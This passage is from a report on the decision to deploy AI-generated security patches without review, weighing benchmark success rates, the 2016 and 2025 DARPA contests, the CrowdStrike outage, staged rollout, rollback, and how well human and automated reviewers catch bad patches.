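The mix of errors matters because the decision model treats a patch that leaves the flaw open differently from one that closes it but breaks something else. In FLAWED, 74% of the patches were bad and at least 49.4% of all patches left the flaw open, so o, the share of bad patches that leave the flaw open, is at least two-thirds. Team Atlanta's counts put o at about two-thirds at most, if every patch in the four middle rows left some opening. Among the *PatchBench* patches from Codex that got past the PoC and then failed, about 41% still crashed on a related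 input. A reasonable range for o is 40% to 70%.

For the exposed server, with its 5% chance of a breach during review and the invented bad-patch harm of $50,000, 70% gives

q* = 1 - 100,000/(50,000 + 0.7 × 100,000) = 17%

At 40%, q* is zero. The 33% figure was too strict because it came from assuming that every bad patch leaves the flaw open. Even FLAWED's 26% is enough to justify patching this server immediately, although such a patch will probably be bad. The result depends heavily on the $50,000, which is too low if people trust a patch that doesn't work.

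### Whether a bad fix is worse than none

A patch that stops the PoC but damages part of a feature is sometimes worse than no fix, but not always. Le and colleagues call such a patch "strictly worse than no fix at all" because it gives false assurance and hides the flaw, but their own PHP example is a counterexample. The defensive patch does stop PHP from reading text that isn't there, though it also breaks an unusual but legal call. On the exposed server, where leaving a flaw open during review costs $100,000 on average, that patch is worse than waiting only if the broken call does more than $100,000 of damage.

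Suppose a patch breaks nothing but leaves the flaw open. If the owner installs it on a private server and the review goes ahead as planned, they are no worse off than if they had waited, because the server is exposed for the same 14 days either way. They may be slightly better off, since attackers who copy the public PoC without understanding it will fail. H and q* are then both zero, so any chance of success justifies installing the patch.

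Even when a wrong patch breaks nothing, it does harm if people stop looking for the mistake. Suppose the patch closes the ticket, the reviewer moves on, and nobody notices the mistake until 30 days after the review would have ended. At the exposed server's attack rate, those extra days cost about $200,000 on average. Setting H to $200,000 raises q* from zero to 67%.

False assurance can last much longer than a month. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2016 human-written fix in plexus-utils, a library that Java build tools use to unpack archives. The fix was meant to stop malicious archives from writing files outside the destination folder. It checked that each file's path began with the folder's path, but didn't require a separator after the folder's name. If the folder was /tmp/x/target, a file in /tmp/x/target_EVIL still passed the check. The project added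 the missing separator in 2025, more than nine years later.

A team can avoid much of this harm by keeping the ticket open after an unreviewed patch goes live. Keeping it open takes almost no effort, but someone still has to review the patch even though the emergency appears to be over.

### Why these are not base rates

The figures so far don't measure how likely a model is to correctly fix the next flaw in an ordinary company's software. *PatchBench* kept only flaws whose official fix was outside the functions in the crash report, and fewer than a third of the flaws in SEC-bench are of that kind. If Codex correctly fixed 59% of such flaws and 90% of the rest (the 90% is a guess), its overall rate would be about 80%.

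*SecProbe* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build 353 deliberately difficult tasks. In each, a model had to find an unknown number of planted flaws in a project and fix all of them without breaking anything. The best of nine models succeeded 28% of the time. That score is useful for comparing strong models, as the tasks were meant to do, but it combines the chance of missing a flaw with the chance of fixing it badly. Someone who already has a patch for a known flaw needs to know only the chance that the fix is bad.

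At the other extreme, *EviRepair* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 96% on SEC-bench, using a system in which separate agents check the diagnosis before any of them writes a patch. But SEC-bench checks only whether the PoC still works, and its flaws are old and public, so the agents may be recalling some of the fixes from memory. Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches on SEC-bench were nearly identical to the official fix. When they changed the code around each flaw in *PatchBench* to prevent such recall, the share fell almost to zero.

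For *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) planted new flaws in 250 copies of real projects and told the agents neither what the flaws were nor where to look. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in a tool called OpenCode, succeeded 58% of the time. The same model in the same tool succeeded 88% of the time on one benchmark and 90% on another in tests by Shi and colleagues, where the agents had more time and a description of the flaw. The 30-point gap is nearly twice as large as the improvement from Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7 on the maintainers' tests.

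*CWE-bench* dates from November 2026 and covers newer models than the others. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 67%, followed by Muse Wonder at 66%, Gemini 4 Argon at 65% and GPT-6 Astra at 64%. These rates include failures to find the flaw, so the rate for fixing a known flaw should be higher. Team Atlanta's results also show fast progress, and they compare results on the same flaws. In 2025, Claude Code correctly fixed 52% of the contest's 63 flaws, and by February 2026 the best setups fixed 71%. Among patches that passed the automatic checks, the share that was right rose from 62% to about 80%. The contest's organisers had planted those flaws too, but they aimed to cover a variety of projects, not to make the flaws especially hard.

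| Study | Flaws | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mierczuk and colleagues | 6 recent, complex flaws | 26% (average of two models) |
| Luo and colleagues | 353 planted flaw tasks, built to be hard | 28% |
| Shen and colleagues | 213 flaws with a cause far from the crash | 59% |
| Le and colleagues | 112 past bugs with maintainers' tests | 61% |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | 250 tasks with unknown planted flaws | 67% |
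| Team Atlanta | 63 varied planted flaws | 71% |
| Shi and colleagues | 300 past flaws, PoC check only | 96% |

For an ordinary, well-diagnosed flaw and a patch that has passed the PoC and the project's tests, a sensible starting estimate in late 2026 is a 60% to 80% chance that the patch is correct. That may already be too low, because the best models keep changing. For a flaw whose fix involves several parts of a program, or whose cause nobody has firmly established, about 30% is a safer estimate. Automated patches can't yet meet the 96% needed for the firewalled server in the earlier example, since the only result that high comes from a benchmark that checks only the crash.

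An owner can better estimate whether an automated patch will be wrong by considering the type of flaw than by relying on a general average. When Opus 5.5 tried each of the 250 *CWE-bench* tasks four times, it succeeded every time on 132, failed every time on 52, and had mixed results on only 66, which suggests that success depends mostly on the task. The best agent's success rate was about 80% for cryptography and secrets, but only 58% for flaws in how programs handle requests and decide what to trust.

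### What real projects accept

Benchmarks are artificial, so another measure, though an imperfect one, is how many AI patches real projects merge. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that projects accepted 83% of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex and 45% of those by GitHub's Copilot, counting all kinds of changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) reports that maintainers of Python projects merged 68% of 252 security pull requests by AI agents.

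The 68% is probably similar to the benchmark results only by coincidence. Maintainers can merge a bad patch without noticing, and they reject good ones for many reasons. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that most rejections happen because reviewers abandon the request, somebody has already made the same change, or the build or tests fail. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) describes similar work in which maintainers quickly accepted routine edits from AI but were more sceptical of security changes. This caution could lower the merge rate even if the security patches were no worse.

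Acceptance also depends heavily on a project's habits. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), which studies fixes for slow code rather than security flaws, finds that projects merged 37% of fixes from an agent they had never dealt with, but 70% once they had merged at least 20 of its changes. The most receptive projects merged 96% of Codex's fixes, and 97% of those merges had no third-party review. They are little evidence of quality, because the projects had more or less stopped checking, but they show that unreviewed patching, in the maintainers' sense, is already routine in some places.

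### How often people get it wrong

None of these studies asked people to fix the same flaws under the same conditions, so a success rate of 60% or 70% can't be compared directly with a human one. Human patches fail too. In 2002, Beattie and colleagues found that 18% of vendor patches had been revised or withdrawn. Flyingpenguin notes that both of the human fixes in FLAWED that could be checked were faulty. One was the Linux fix with the off-by-one bug. The other was in the web server freenginx, whose maintainers replaced a patch from Trail of Bits with their own and introduced a crash that any visitor could trigger. Two cases are too few to estimate how often human patches fail, and these two came to notice because they went wrong.

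*P2Patch* has better evidence. Iranmanesh and colleagues studied 101 published flaws in C, C++ and Java projects and wrote attacks that still worked after the official fix. The projects eventually closed 14 of the gaps these attacks used, taking up to nine and a half years. These figures don't give an error rate, because one fix may leave several gaps and other gaps may still be open.

Patches that Claude Code wrote in a single pass were often incomplete. They blocked 78% of the attacks that the developers' official fixes had blocked, though they also blocked 42% of the attacks that those fixes had missed. In a separate experiment, an AI attacker targeted patches that had already stopped its first exploit, and in 41% of runs it found another way in.

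But human error has little effect on whether to wait. The decision model assumed that a reviewer who rejects a bad patch can supply a good replacement. If 18% of the replacements are also bad, and do as much harm as the patches they replace, the effect is the same as if the reviewer caught only 82% of bad patches. If every bad patch leaves the flaw open, q* then falls from 33% to 29% on the exposed server and from 96% to 95% behind the firewall.

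## What a bad patch costs and how much of it can be undone

So far this report has used an invented figure of $50,000 for H, the harm of a bad patch. Real figures are scarce, partly because few organisations have let machines patch live systems without human approval. Seven machines did so in a 2016 contest, and lost points whenever a patch broke or slowed a service.

### Seven machines patch without approval

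DARPA held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas in August 2016. *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (DARPA, 2016) describes almost ten hours of play for a $2 million first prize. The organisers had hidden flaws in small network services, and every machine ran its own copy of each service. The machines had to find the flaws, patch their own copies and break into everyone else's, with no human help.

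Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), in *House Rules*, explain the scoring. In each of 96 rounds, a machine's score for a service was

100 × availability × security × evaluation

| Factor | Range | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | 0 to 1 | Whether the service still worked, and how much time and memory it used |
| Security | 1 or 2 | 2 if no rival broke into the service that round, 1 if any did |
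| Evaluation | 1 to 2 | 1 plus the share of the six rivals whose copies the machine broke into |

Because the factors multiply, good attacks couldn't make up for a service that was down. The organisers also set a service's availability to zero for one round when it was replaced, to imitate real downtime.

Excluding points for attacking others, an unpatched service earned 200 points in a round when nobody broke into it and 100 when somebody did. Patching a service that nobody was breaking into lost 200 points immediately, and even a perfect patch had to prevent break-ins in two later rounds to make up the loss. In a worked example from Shellphish (2016), the team behind the machine Mechanical Phish, a patch cuts availability to 0.8, so the service earns 160 points a round from then on. That is better than leaving the service alone only if rivals would break into the original in more than 40%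 of rounds.

Rivals broke into only 20 of the 82 services during the final. Price and colleagues concluded that patching only after a successful attack would have scored higher. They also found that at least two teams had significantly slowed their own services with flawed patches.

A later reanalysis of the published data calculated what a machine would have scored by doing nothing. In *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson separately compares the points each machine's defences gained and lost. The table shows the two analyses side by side.

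| Machine | Total score | Net gain from defence |
|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 8,372 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 1,630 |
| Doing nothing (hypothetical) | 258,500 | – |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | -12,146 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | -10,429 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | -17,197 |
| Jima | 246,437 | -10,659 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | -24,690 |

A machine that did nothing would have come third and won $750,000. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) cites a competitor whose own simulation also put an idle machine in third place.

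The reanalysis uses the organisers' round scores without checking them. It may also leave out some attacks that failed only because every rival had already patched, but would have worked on a machine that never patched. The idle machine's score implies 259 successful break-ins, counting one per service per round, out of 1,422 chances. Its third place isn't secure, because another 41 break-ins would have dropped it behind Mechanical Phish.

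Davidson was on the Xandra team, one of the two with a positive net gain; the table shows none for the other five. Defence lost the seven machines about 114,000 points in total on services that nobody broke into and gained them about 49,000 on services that somebody did. Mayhem won the contest while ranking sixth for security and first for availability. It did nothing for roughly the last 30 rounds because game data reached it too late.

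The contest took place before language models could write patches, and its results overstate the case for leaving software unpatched. The services were so small that a little extra memory use could ruin an availability score. Much of the loss also came from the one-round penalty, which applied even to a perfect patch. A real owner usually has to restart the service whether the patch goes in today or after review, while a contest machine could avoid the restart by never patching.

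### How a later contest priced wrong patches

DARPA's next contest of this kind, the AI Cyber Challenge, held its final in August 2025. In the official scoring guide, AIxCC (2025) set the value of a correct patch at

6 × (0.5 + time left / (2 × total time))

so a patch was worth 6 points at the start and 3 at the deadline. The guide then multiplied a system's whole score on each challenge by

1 - (1 - r)^4

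where r is the accurate share of its submissions. At 90% accuracy the penalty is negligible. At 50% it is about 6%, at 40% about 13%, and at 25% about 32%.

Suppose a system has two candidate patches for one flaw, only one of which is correct, and submits nothing else. Sending both immediately scores 6 × 0.9375, or about 5.6 points. Testing them first and sending only the correct one scores more only if the tests take less than an eighth of the time allowed. If they take longer, the delay loses more points than the wrong patch would.

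Submitting many wrong patches could still lower a team's rank. *SoK* shows that Theori, whose system did this, lost 16.3 points to the accuracy penalty and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Without penalties, Theori would have been second. Three systems, including Theori's, could write a patch without first proving that the flaw existed. All three held those patches back to limit the damage, one of them until 30 minutes before the deadline.

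Patches that failed to build, fixed no known flaw or duplicated another patch counted as inaccurate. A patch that built but failed the functional tests scored nothing but didn't lower r. The guide explains that developers normally submit a change, see which tests fail and try again. That makes sense for a proposed patch, which wastes some time if it fails but doesn't take down a service. The 2016 machines were running their patches, so they lost points for a broken function in every round until they fixed it. The newer contest's penalties are therefore a poor basis for estimating H for an owner who skips approval.

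### One faulty update, 8.5 million machines

The best evidence on the harm a bad automatic update can do comes from CrowdStrike, whose Falcon software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a new file of attack patterns, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed. The file was a security update that reached customers automatically, without their approval. It differed from an AI patch in that CrowdStrike's engineers develop the patterns, and it didn't fix a vulnerability.

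CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs defined for one type of pattern and the 20 that the program supplied. Every earlier file had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the program never had to read it. The July file required a specific value, so the program tried to read a 21st input past the end of its list and crashed, which also crashed Windows.

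Like a plausible patch, the file had passed every check. The automatic validator was also written for 21 inputs, so it missed the error. The engineers had tested this type of pattern by hand and by machine, but always with the setting that accepted anything.

CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC and corrected it 78 minutes later, at 05:27 (CrowdStrike, *Technical Details*, 2024). In that time the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices belonged to companies that run critical services.

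Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. That figure covers lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix is an insurer, and large estimates help to sell insurance, but the figure also omits losses outside the Fortune 500.

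Losses varied widely by industry. Parametrix puts the cost to six airlines at about $860 million, or $143 million each. The 130 manufacturers on the list lost $36 million between them, under $300,000 each. Part of that gap exists because fewer manufacturers were affected. The rest presumably reflects how much each business depends on its computers from hour to hour, and an owner can estimate that dependence before knowing anything about the patch.

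The outage cost 125 of the 500 companies an average of about $43 million each. If one bad patch in a thousand did damage on that scale, those rare cases would add $43,000 to H, nearly as much as the entire $50,000 used for H in the earlier examples. For a large organisation, H may therefore depend mostly on disasters too rare to appear in its own records.

### Why simultaneous failures cost more

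When every machine crashes at once, there is no spare to switch to, and machines have to wait their turn for repair. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) note in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* that staff couldn't install the repair over the internet, so somebody had to work on each crashed computer directly.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the hospital with forty web servers has one technician, who needs half an hour to repair each machine. Forty crashes spread over a year would cause 20 machine-hours of downtime. If all forty machines crash at once, the last one is back up after 20 hours, and the total is 410 machine-hours. The same number of crashes causes about twenty times as much downtime, not counting the added harm of having no spare servers to take over.

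CrowdStrike could have limited this. According to an archived statement from CrowdStrike (2024), new versions of the Falcon program were released in stages, first to the company's own staff and then to early adopters. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file was a different kind of update that those protections didn't cover.

### The outages of November 2026

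Patches came under suspicion again in November 2026. *Patch Me If You Can* (Kuo, 2026) lists a week of failures in which Microsoft Outlook went down for users in more than 70 countries, thousands of US flights were grounded, and customers of several large banks had trouble accessing their accounts. A classified National Security Agency (NSA) network also failed.

Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun report, based on three sources, that bank executives and the NSA had blamed outages on attempts to fix flaws that AI had found. The quoted claim covers only AI's role in finding the flaws, although the phrase "AI-driven patches" suggests that AI wrote the fixes. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, similarly describes IT teams scrambling to fix what AI uncovers, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA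 blame US outages on rushed fixes*, blames haste.

The official explanations Kuo mentions were more ordinary: a router, a network upgrade and a software release. A patch is one kind of software release, so a bad patch is possible but unconfirmed. No one seems to have traced a well-documented outage to an AI-written patch yet. That is weak evidence that such patches are safe, because a person still has to accept each fix from the main patch-writing tools.

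A larger number of patches could explain a rise in outages even if each one is no riskier than before. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in one month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. If each fix had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an outage, an organisation that installed 1,200 of them would have about a 70% chance of at least one outage.

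### Stopping a bad patch early

After its outage, CrowdStrike began rolling out attack-pattern updates in stages too. Between stages, the company waits and collects data on whether the machines are working properly, and it rolls the update back if it sees problems. A 1% first stage in July 2024 would have reached about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. The fault would have been easy to spot because it crashed the machines.

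Suppose a patch breaks every machine it is installed on, at a cost of $500 each. A company that installs it on all 10,000 of its machines at once loses $5,000,000. If the company starts with 1% of the machines and stops there, it breaks 100 machines and loses $50,000.

That assumes somebody notices the fault. Companies usually rely on health checks, which automatically test whether a machine still starts, answers requests and does its main jobs. The table shows the average cost when the checks detect only some of these faults before the rollout continues, and the rest reach every machine.

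| Faults the health checks notice | First stage of 1% | First stage of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| 99% | $99,500 | $54,950 |
| 90% | $545,000 | $504,500 |
| 50% | $2,525,000 | $2,502,500 |

When health checks detect 90% of faults, shrinking the first stage to one-tenth the size saves only about $40,000. Improving the checks to detect 99% saves more than ten times as much. A company with mediocre health checks should therefore improve them before adjusting the size of the first stage.

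Staged rollout also depends on what the checks measure. The wrong OpenSC patch left a program that started normally but rejected every valid name, so a check would detect the fault only if it tried to create a file. Slow faults can also go unnoticed in the first stage. Beattie and colleagues found a median of 17.5 days before anyone announced a problem with a bad vendor patch, and few companies would hold an urgent fix in its first stage that long. A patch that leaves the flaw open may pass every health check forever, because the machine works normally until someone attacks it. Staged rollout therefore lowers the part of H that comes from outages and broken functions, but does little about false assurance.

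A staged rollout also delays good patches. Suppose one patch in a hundred would break all 10,000 machines, and the checks detect 90% of such faults. Starting with 1% of the machines then saves an average of about $45,000 per patch. If the first stage lasts a day and a breach costs $2,000,000, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of a breach that day is below about 2.2%. The exposed server's rate of 0.37% a day is well under that. During a fast-moving attack, the company might cut the first stage to an hour, which is still long enough to catch a patch that crashes machines.

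### Rolling back, or switching something off

Staged rollout limits how many systems a fault reaches, and rollback shortens the time it lasts. Automatic rollback can remove a good patch or fail to remove a bad one, as two machines showed in the 2016 contest. One reverted to the original program whenever a patched service seemed to be performing badly, so it sometimes removed a good patch when an unrelated service was using up the processor. The other kept running patched services that scored zero, because its team had at the last minute deleted the code for responding to poor availability.

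Removing a patch that closed the flaw reopens it, so rolling back isn't always cheaper. Suppose a patch on the exposed server closes the flaw but breaks a feature, and the broken feature costs $40,000 over the two weeks it takes to write a better patch. Leaving the flaw open for those two weeks would cost $100,000 on average, so the owner should keep the bad patch. The same exposure would cost only $2,000 on the server behind the firewall, so the owner should roll back there. An automatic rollback triggered only by poor service health would be a mistake on the exposed server.

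Vendors often put many fixes into one update, so an owner who rolls it back because of one bad fix may lose all the good ones too.

Sometimes the owner can avoid the choice by switching off the vulnerable feature, or by filtering out the requests that exploit it, until someone has reviewed the patch. Suppose switching off the feature on the exposed server costs $1,000 a day and closes the flaw completely. Two weeks without it cost $14,000. For the patch with an 80% chance of being a clean fix, patching now costs $30,000 on average and waiting with the feature on costs $100,000. Switching the feature off is cheaper than either, and would be at any cost up to about $2,100 a day.

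The owner knows roughly what a temporary measure will break and can easily reverse it, since turning a feature back on doesn't involve new code. Filters are less predictable. Most teams in the 2016 contest avoided them, and some said afterwards that they couldn't estimate how much a filter would slow their services. A filter can also miss a variation on the attack, as a narrow patch can, so an owner who relies on one should still count some exposure.

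### What stays broken after a rollback

Rolling back a patch restores the old version of the program but doesn't undo what the patched version did in the meantime. It also requires a machine that still works well enough to accept the old version. CrowdStrike corrected its file within 78 minutes, but a machine stuck in a cycle of crashing and restarting couldn't simply download the correction.

Suppose a bad patch makes a billing system round prices incorrectly, and nobody notices for three days. Rolling back stops the errors, but the wrong invoices have already gone out. Restoring the database from a backup would remove the incorrect records along with three days of correct ones. Somebody has to go through the records by hand, and the amount of work depends mainly on how long the fault went unnoticed. A copy of the data from just before the patch and a log of every change since make this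 easier.

An outage can leave gaps in the data even when the software corrupts nothing. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* describes clinicians at a large US hospital group recording patient information on paper. Once the computers were back, staff had to rush to update the electronic records.

Data theft is even harder to undo. If a patch leaves the flaw open or adds a new one, an attacker may copy the company's data before anyone finds the mistake. The company can change its passwords and keys, but it can't make a patient's medical history private again. Results from 2016 are mildly reassuring about new flaws. Price and colleagues found no evidence that any machine had exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced, although the machines could inspect each other's patches. But those machines also missed many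 of the planted flaws, and attackers have much better tools now.

An owner estimating H should therefore estimate permanent damage separately from downtime. Faster rollback might cut a four-hour outage to ten minutes and reduce the harm from downtime almost in proportion, but it would not recover the only copy of a file that the patch deleted in its first second.

### Hospitals and industrial control systems

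Some harm from a bad patch is physical, and software can't reverse it. This is the usual argument for patching hospital equipment and industrial controllers slowly, since an outage there might do more damage than a breach.

For hospitals as a whole, the typical breach looks worse than the typical bad update. Tully and colleagues detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals after the CrowdStrike update. Among hospital organisations whose connection to patient records stopped responding, the median downtime was 5.1 hours. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the same incident, says that when a successful attack forces a hospital onto backup procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million. That average is over a hundred times the median downtime after the update.

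Leaving hospital systems unpatched has done serious harm too. In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier in the versions it still supported. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* says that the attack hit 50 UK National Health Service hospitals, cancelled almost 20,000 appointments and cost £92 million.

Waiting can still be right, because a breach during a short review is much less likely than a fault in an unreviewed patch. Suppose a breach does a hundred times as much harm as an outage and has a 0.1% chance of happening during the review. On average, waiting then does a tenth as much harm as an outage. If the patch closes the flaw but has more than a 10% chance of causing an outage, reviewing it first does less harm on average.

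Averages also obscure the machines whose failure could do the most harm. Of the 1,098 disrupted services that Tully and colleagues examined, 239 dealt directly with patients, including systems for fetal monitoring and for viewing scans. The researchers measured the disruptions from outside, over the internet, so they couldn't tell whether any patient was harmed. A hospital could reasonably let a patch install automatically on its donations page but not on a fetal monitor, because even if the patch is equally likely to be faulty on both, only the monitor's failure could injure somebody.

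Industrial control systems run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and furnaces. Restarting a controller at the wrong moment can stop the equipment, and restoring the old software won't repair any resulting damage. A glass factory, for example, has to keep its furnace hot day and night because glass that hardens inside can ruin it.

Suppose that losing the furnace costs $5,000,000, whether a bad patch or an attacker stops the controller, and that one bad patch in ten would stop it. If the other bad patches do no harm, H is $500,000. The controller is on an isolated network, so the chance of a breach during the review is only 0.1%, and the exposure loss is $5,000. The required correctness rate is then about 99%, whether or not bad patches leave the flaw open. An attacker might do more damage than a bad patch, perhaps by disabling the safety systems first. If a breach would do ten times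 as much damage, the required rate is still about 90%.

These numbers support the Australian advice to protect critical infrastructure in other ways when patching is the riskier choice. The factory could cut the controller's remaining network connections on the day it learns of the flaw, then install the patch at the next planned shutdown, when the furnace is already cold.

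## What review and automatic checks catch

The glass factory's next planned shutdown may be months away, which leaves plenty of time to examine the patch, but that time helps only if the examination finds the faults. The examples so far mostly use an assumed catch rate, s, of 100% or 50%, with little evidence for either.

### Students judging 34 patches

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment at VU Amsterdam. *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches* (2022) contains only the plan, published in advance. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) report the results.

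In one study, 72 master's students in computer science reviewed candidate patches for seven real flaws in open-source Java projects. Each flaw came with four or five patches from older repair tools, 34 in total, and every patch had passed its tests. Experts had already judged 7 of the patches correct, 17 wrong and 10 partially correct, meaning they fixed the flaw but might break something else. The students sorted the patches into the same three groups without seeing the experts' verdicts.

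| Experts' verdict | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct | 56% | 22% | 22% |

These percentages follow from the raw counts in the paper's table. The paper's text says that students recognised only 43% of the wrong patches, which doesn't match the table.

If only the patches that a student called correct had gone live, the students would have stopped 91% of the bad patches but also 78% of the good ones. They called most patches wrong, whether or not the experts agreed, and a reviewer who rejected everything would have a catch rate of 100%. So the catch rate, s, means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of good patches that a reviewer or check wrongly stops. Each false alarm leaves the flaw open for longer while someone writes another patch or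 argues for the first one.

The students also chose one patch to adopt for each flaw. When at least one of the available patches was correct, they chose a correct one 51% of the time, compared with 36% for picking at random.

The students were also easily swayed by a label. Halfway through, the researchers told half of them which tool specialised in security and named the wrong tool to the other half. Both groups then adopted more patches from the supposed specialist. The real specialist had produced a correct patch for only one of the seven flaws, and the students who were told the truth changed 17 choices from a correct patch to a wrong one. A reviewer who knows that a patch came from a well-known security AI may also be too ready to accept it.

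Most of the students had never looked for vulnerabilities before, and their training lasted 90 minutes. Professionals who know the code would presumably do better, though the experiment doesn't show how much better. On the other hand, a language model's mistakes may look more convincing than those of the older tools. Papotti and colleagues also cite an experiment with 150 developers in which asking reviewers to focus on security made them more likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a checklist as well made no significant difference.

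### Too many changes to read

A good reviewer will miss more when the queue is long. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 the number of pull requests had roughly tripled, and each reviewer was handling twice as many as before.

The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month but approved twice as many pull requests without comment, which suggests that they had no more attention to give. An approval without comment can still follow a careful reading, since a good change may not need one.

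Suppose a review with comments stops 80% of bad patches and a silent approval stops 10% (both figures are invented). If we leave out the AI reviewers, the company's catch rate would have fallen from about 36% to 22%, even though each kind of review remained as effective as before. A company that estimates s from its most careful reviews will therefore set it much too high.

The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is some evidence that quality didn't collapse. It is weaker evidence about security patches, because developers have to notice that a patch left a flaw open before they would reverse it.

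Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. In the survey, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Since AI began writing code, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often. More than half found code review more draining than before. One interviewee described an AI fix that solved its problem but broke the way almost everyone viewed their mail, which the team realised only after merging it.

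In the same survey, 71% said their reviews now focus more on matters such as design and intent. That may suit ordinary features, but the faults in security patches are often tiny. The incorrect OpenSC patch reversed one condition, which a reviewer thinking about design could easily miss.

AI reviewers might catch those details. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude found all five textbook bugs, including an off-by-one error, in every run. Another set of bugs broke conventions that weren't apparent from the code. For example, one function scheduled aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached its limits for both flying hours and flight cycles, when reaching either should have been enough. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these bugs, depending on the function and the model. With five functions per set, the results are only suggestive, but they support pairing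 an AI reviewer with a person who knows what the program is for.

However, AI review doesn't seem to have solved the problem of volume. In Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used it found keeping up slightly harder than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the most likely to try it. Most users still said it had made their reviews better and faster.

### What operators notice

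Operators' approval catches different problems. In late 2021, healthcare IT staff told Dissanayake and colleagues that patching still needed people for emergencies, old systems that vendors no longer support, and undocumented dependencies between programs. One interviewee couldn't see how AI would find an outage window. Another said that a tool can't automatically shut down a system when the client has four missions under way.

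Hardly any of this involves judging whether the patch is correct. One manager avoided trouble with a faulty Microsoft patch because members of a professional forum had already reported that it caused printer problems. No forum will have reports on a patch that a model has just written for one server. Requiring an operator's approval may prevent a badly timed restart or a conflict with another program, but it probably does little to catch a patch that leaves the flaw open.

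These 2022 findings are partly out of date. The staff complained about having to read long release notes to find out what a patch required. A language model can now do that for them, but the hospital still has to agree to the downtime.

### Comparing the old program with the new one

DeepDiff, the tool from which the OpenSC example comes, tests a patch without needing anyone to specify the right behaviour. Apart from the flaw, it treats the old program as correct, so a patch should change what happens on an attack and nothing else. The main version works as follows:

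1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the old code and the patch and looks for harmless inputs that the two versions would handle differently. It describes each input, the path it would take through both versions, and the difference it expects.
2. An AI agent turns each description into an actual input.
3. DeepDiff runs these inputs on the old program and discards any that crash it.
4. It runs the remaining inputs on both versions and records the values that the affected function writes to its variables.
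5. If the values differ, it flags the patch and keeps the input as evidence.

Any valid name is enough to expose the wrong OpenSC patch this way, even though the project had no test for one.

Sarker and Lahiri tested DeepDiff on memory flaws from 40 open-source projects. They made wrong patches by damaging the developers' fixes, for example by reversing a condition or moving a limit by one. They kept only patches that still stopped the proof of concept, which left 251 wrong patches and 134 correct ones.

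Running the patched program on the harmless inputs and looking only for crashes or failed builds caught 6% of the wrong patches. Comparing its behaviour with that of the old program caught 64%, but also flagged 18% of the correct patches. When the model only read the code, it caught 79% of the wrong patches and flagged 19% of the correct ones. Only 65% of the inputs it proposed produced a difference in behaviour when the researchers ran them, so it may have flagged some patches for the wrong reasons.

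DeepDiff's main weakness, as its false alarms show, is that it flags behaviour developers changed on purpose. Another OpenSC function was supposed to release a block of memory if an operation failed. By mistake it released the memory when the operation succeeded, then tried to use it and crashed. The developers corrected the condition, so that a failure now releases the memory and returns an error. The old program carried on after a failure without crashing, so DeepDiff flags the correct new behaviour as suspicious. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29% of the false alarms to limitations in how the tool compares programs.

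A flag is therefore most useful as a question for a reviewer. A reviewer, particularly one with forty other changes to read, can answer "Should the program return an error here?" much more easily than "Is this patch correct?"

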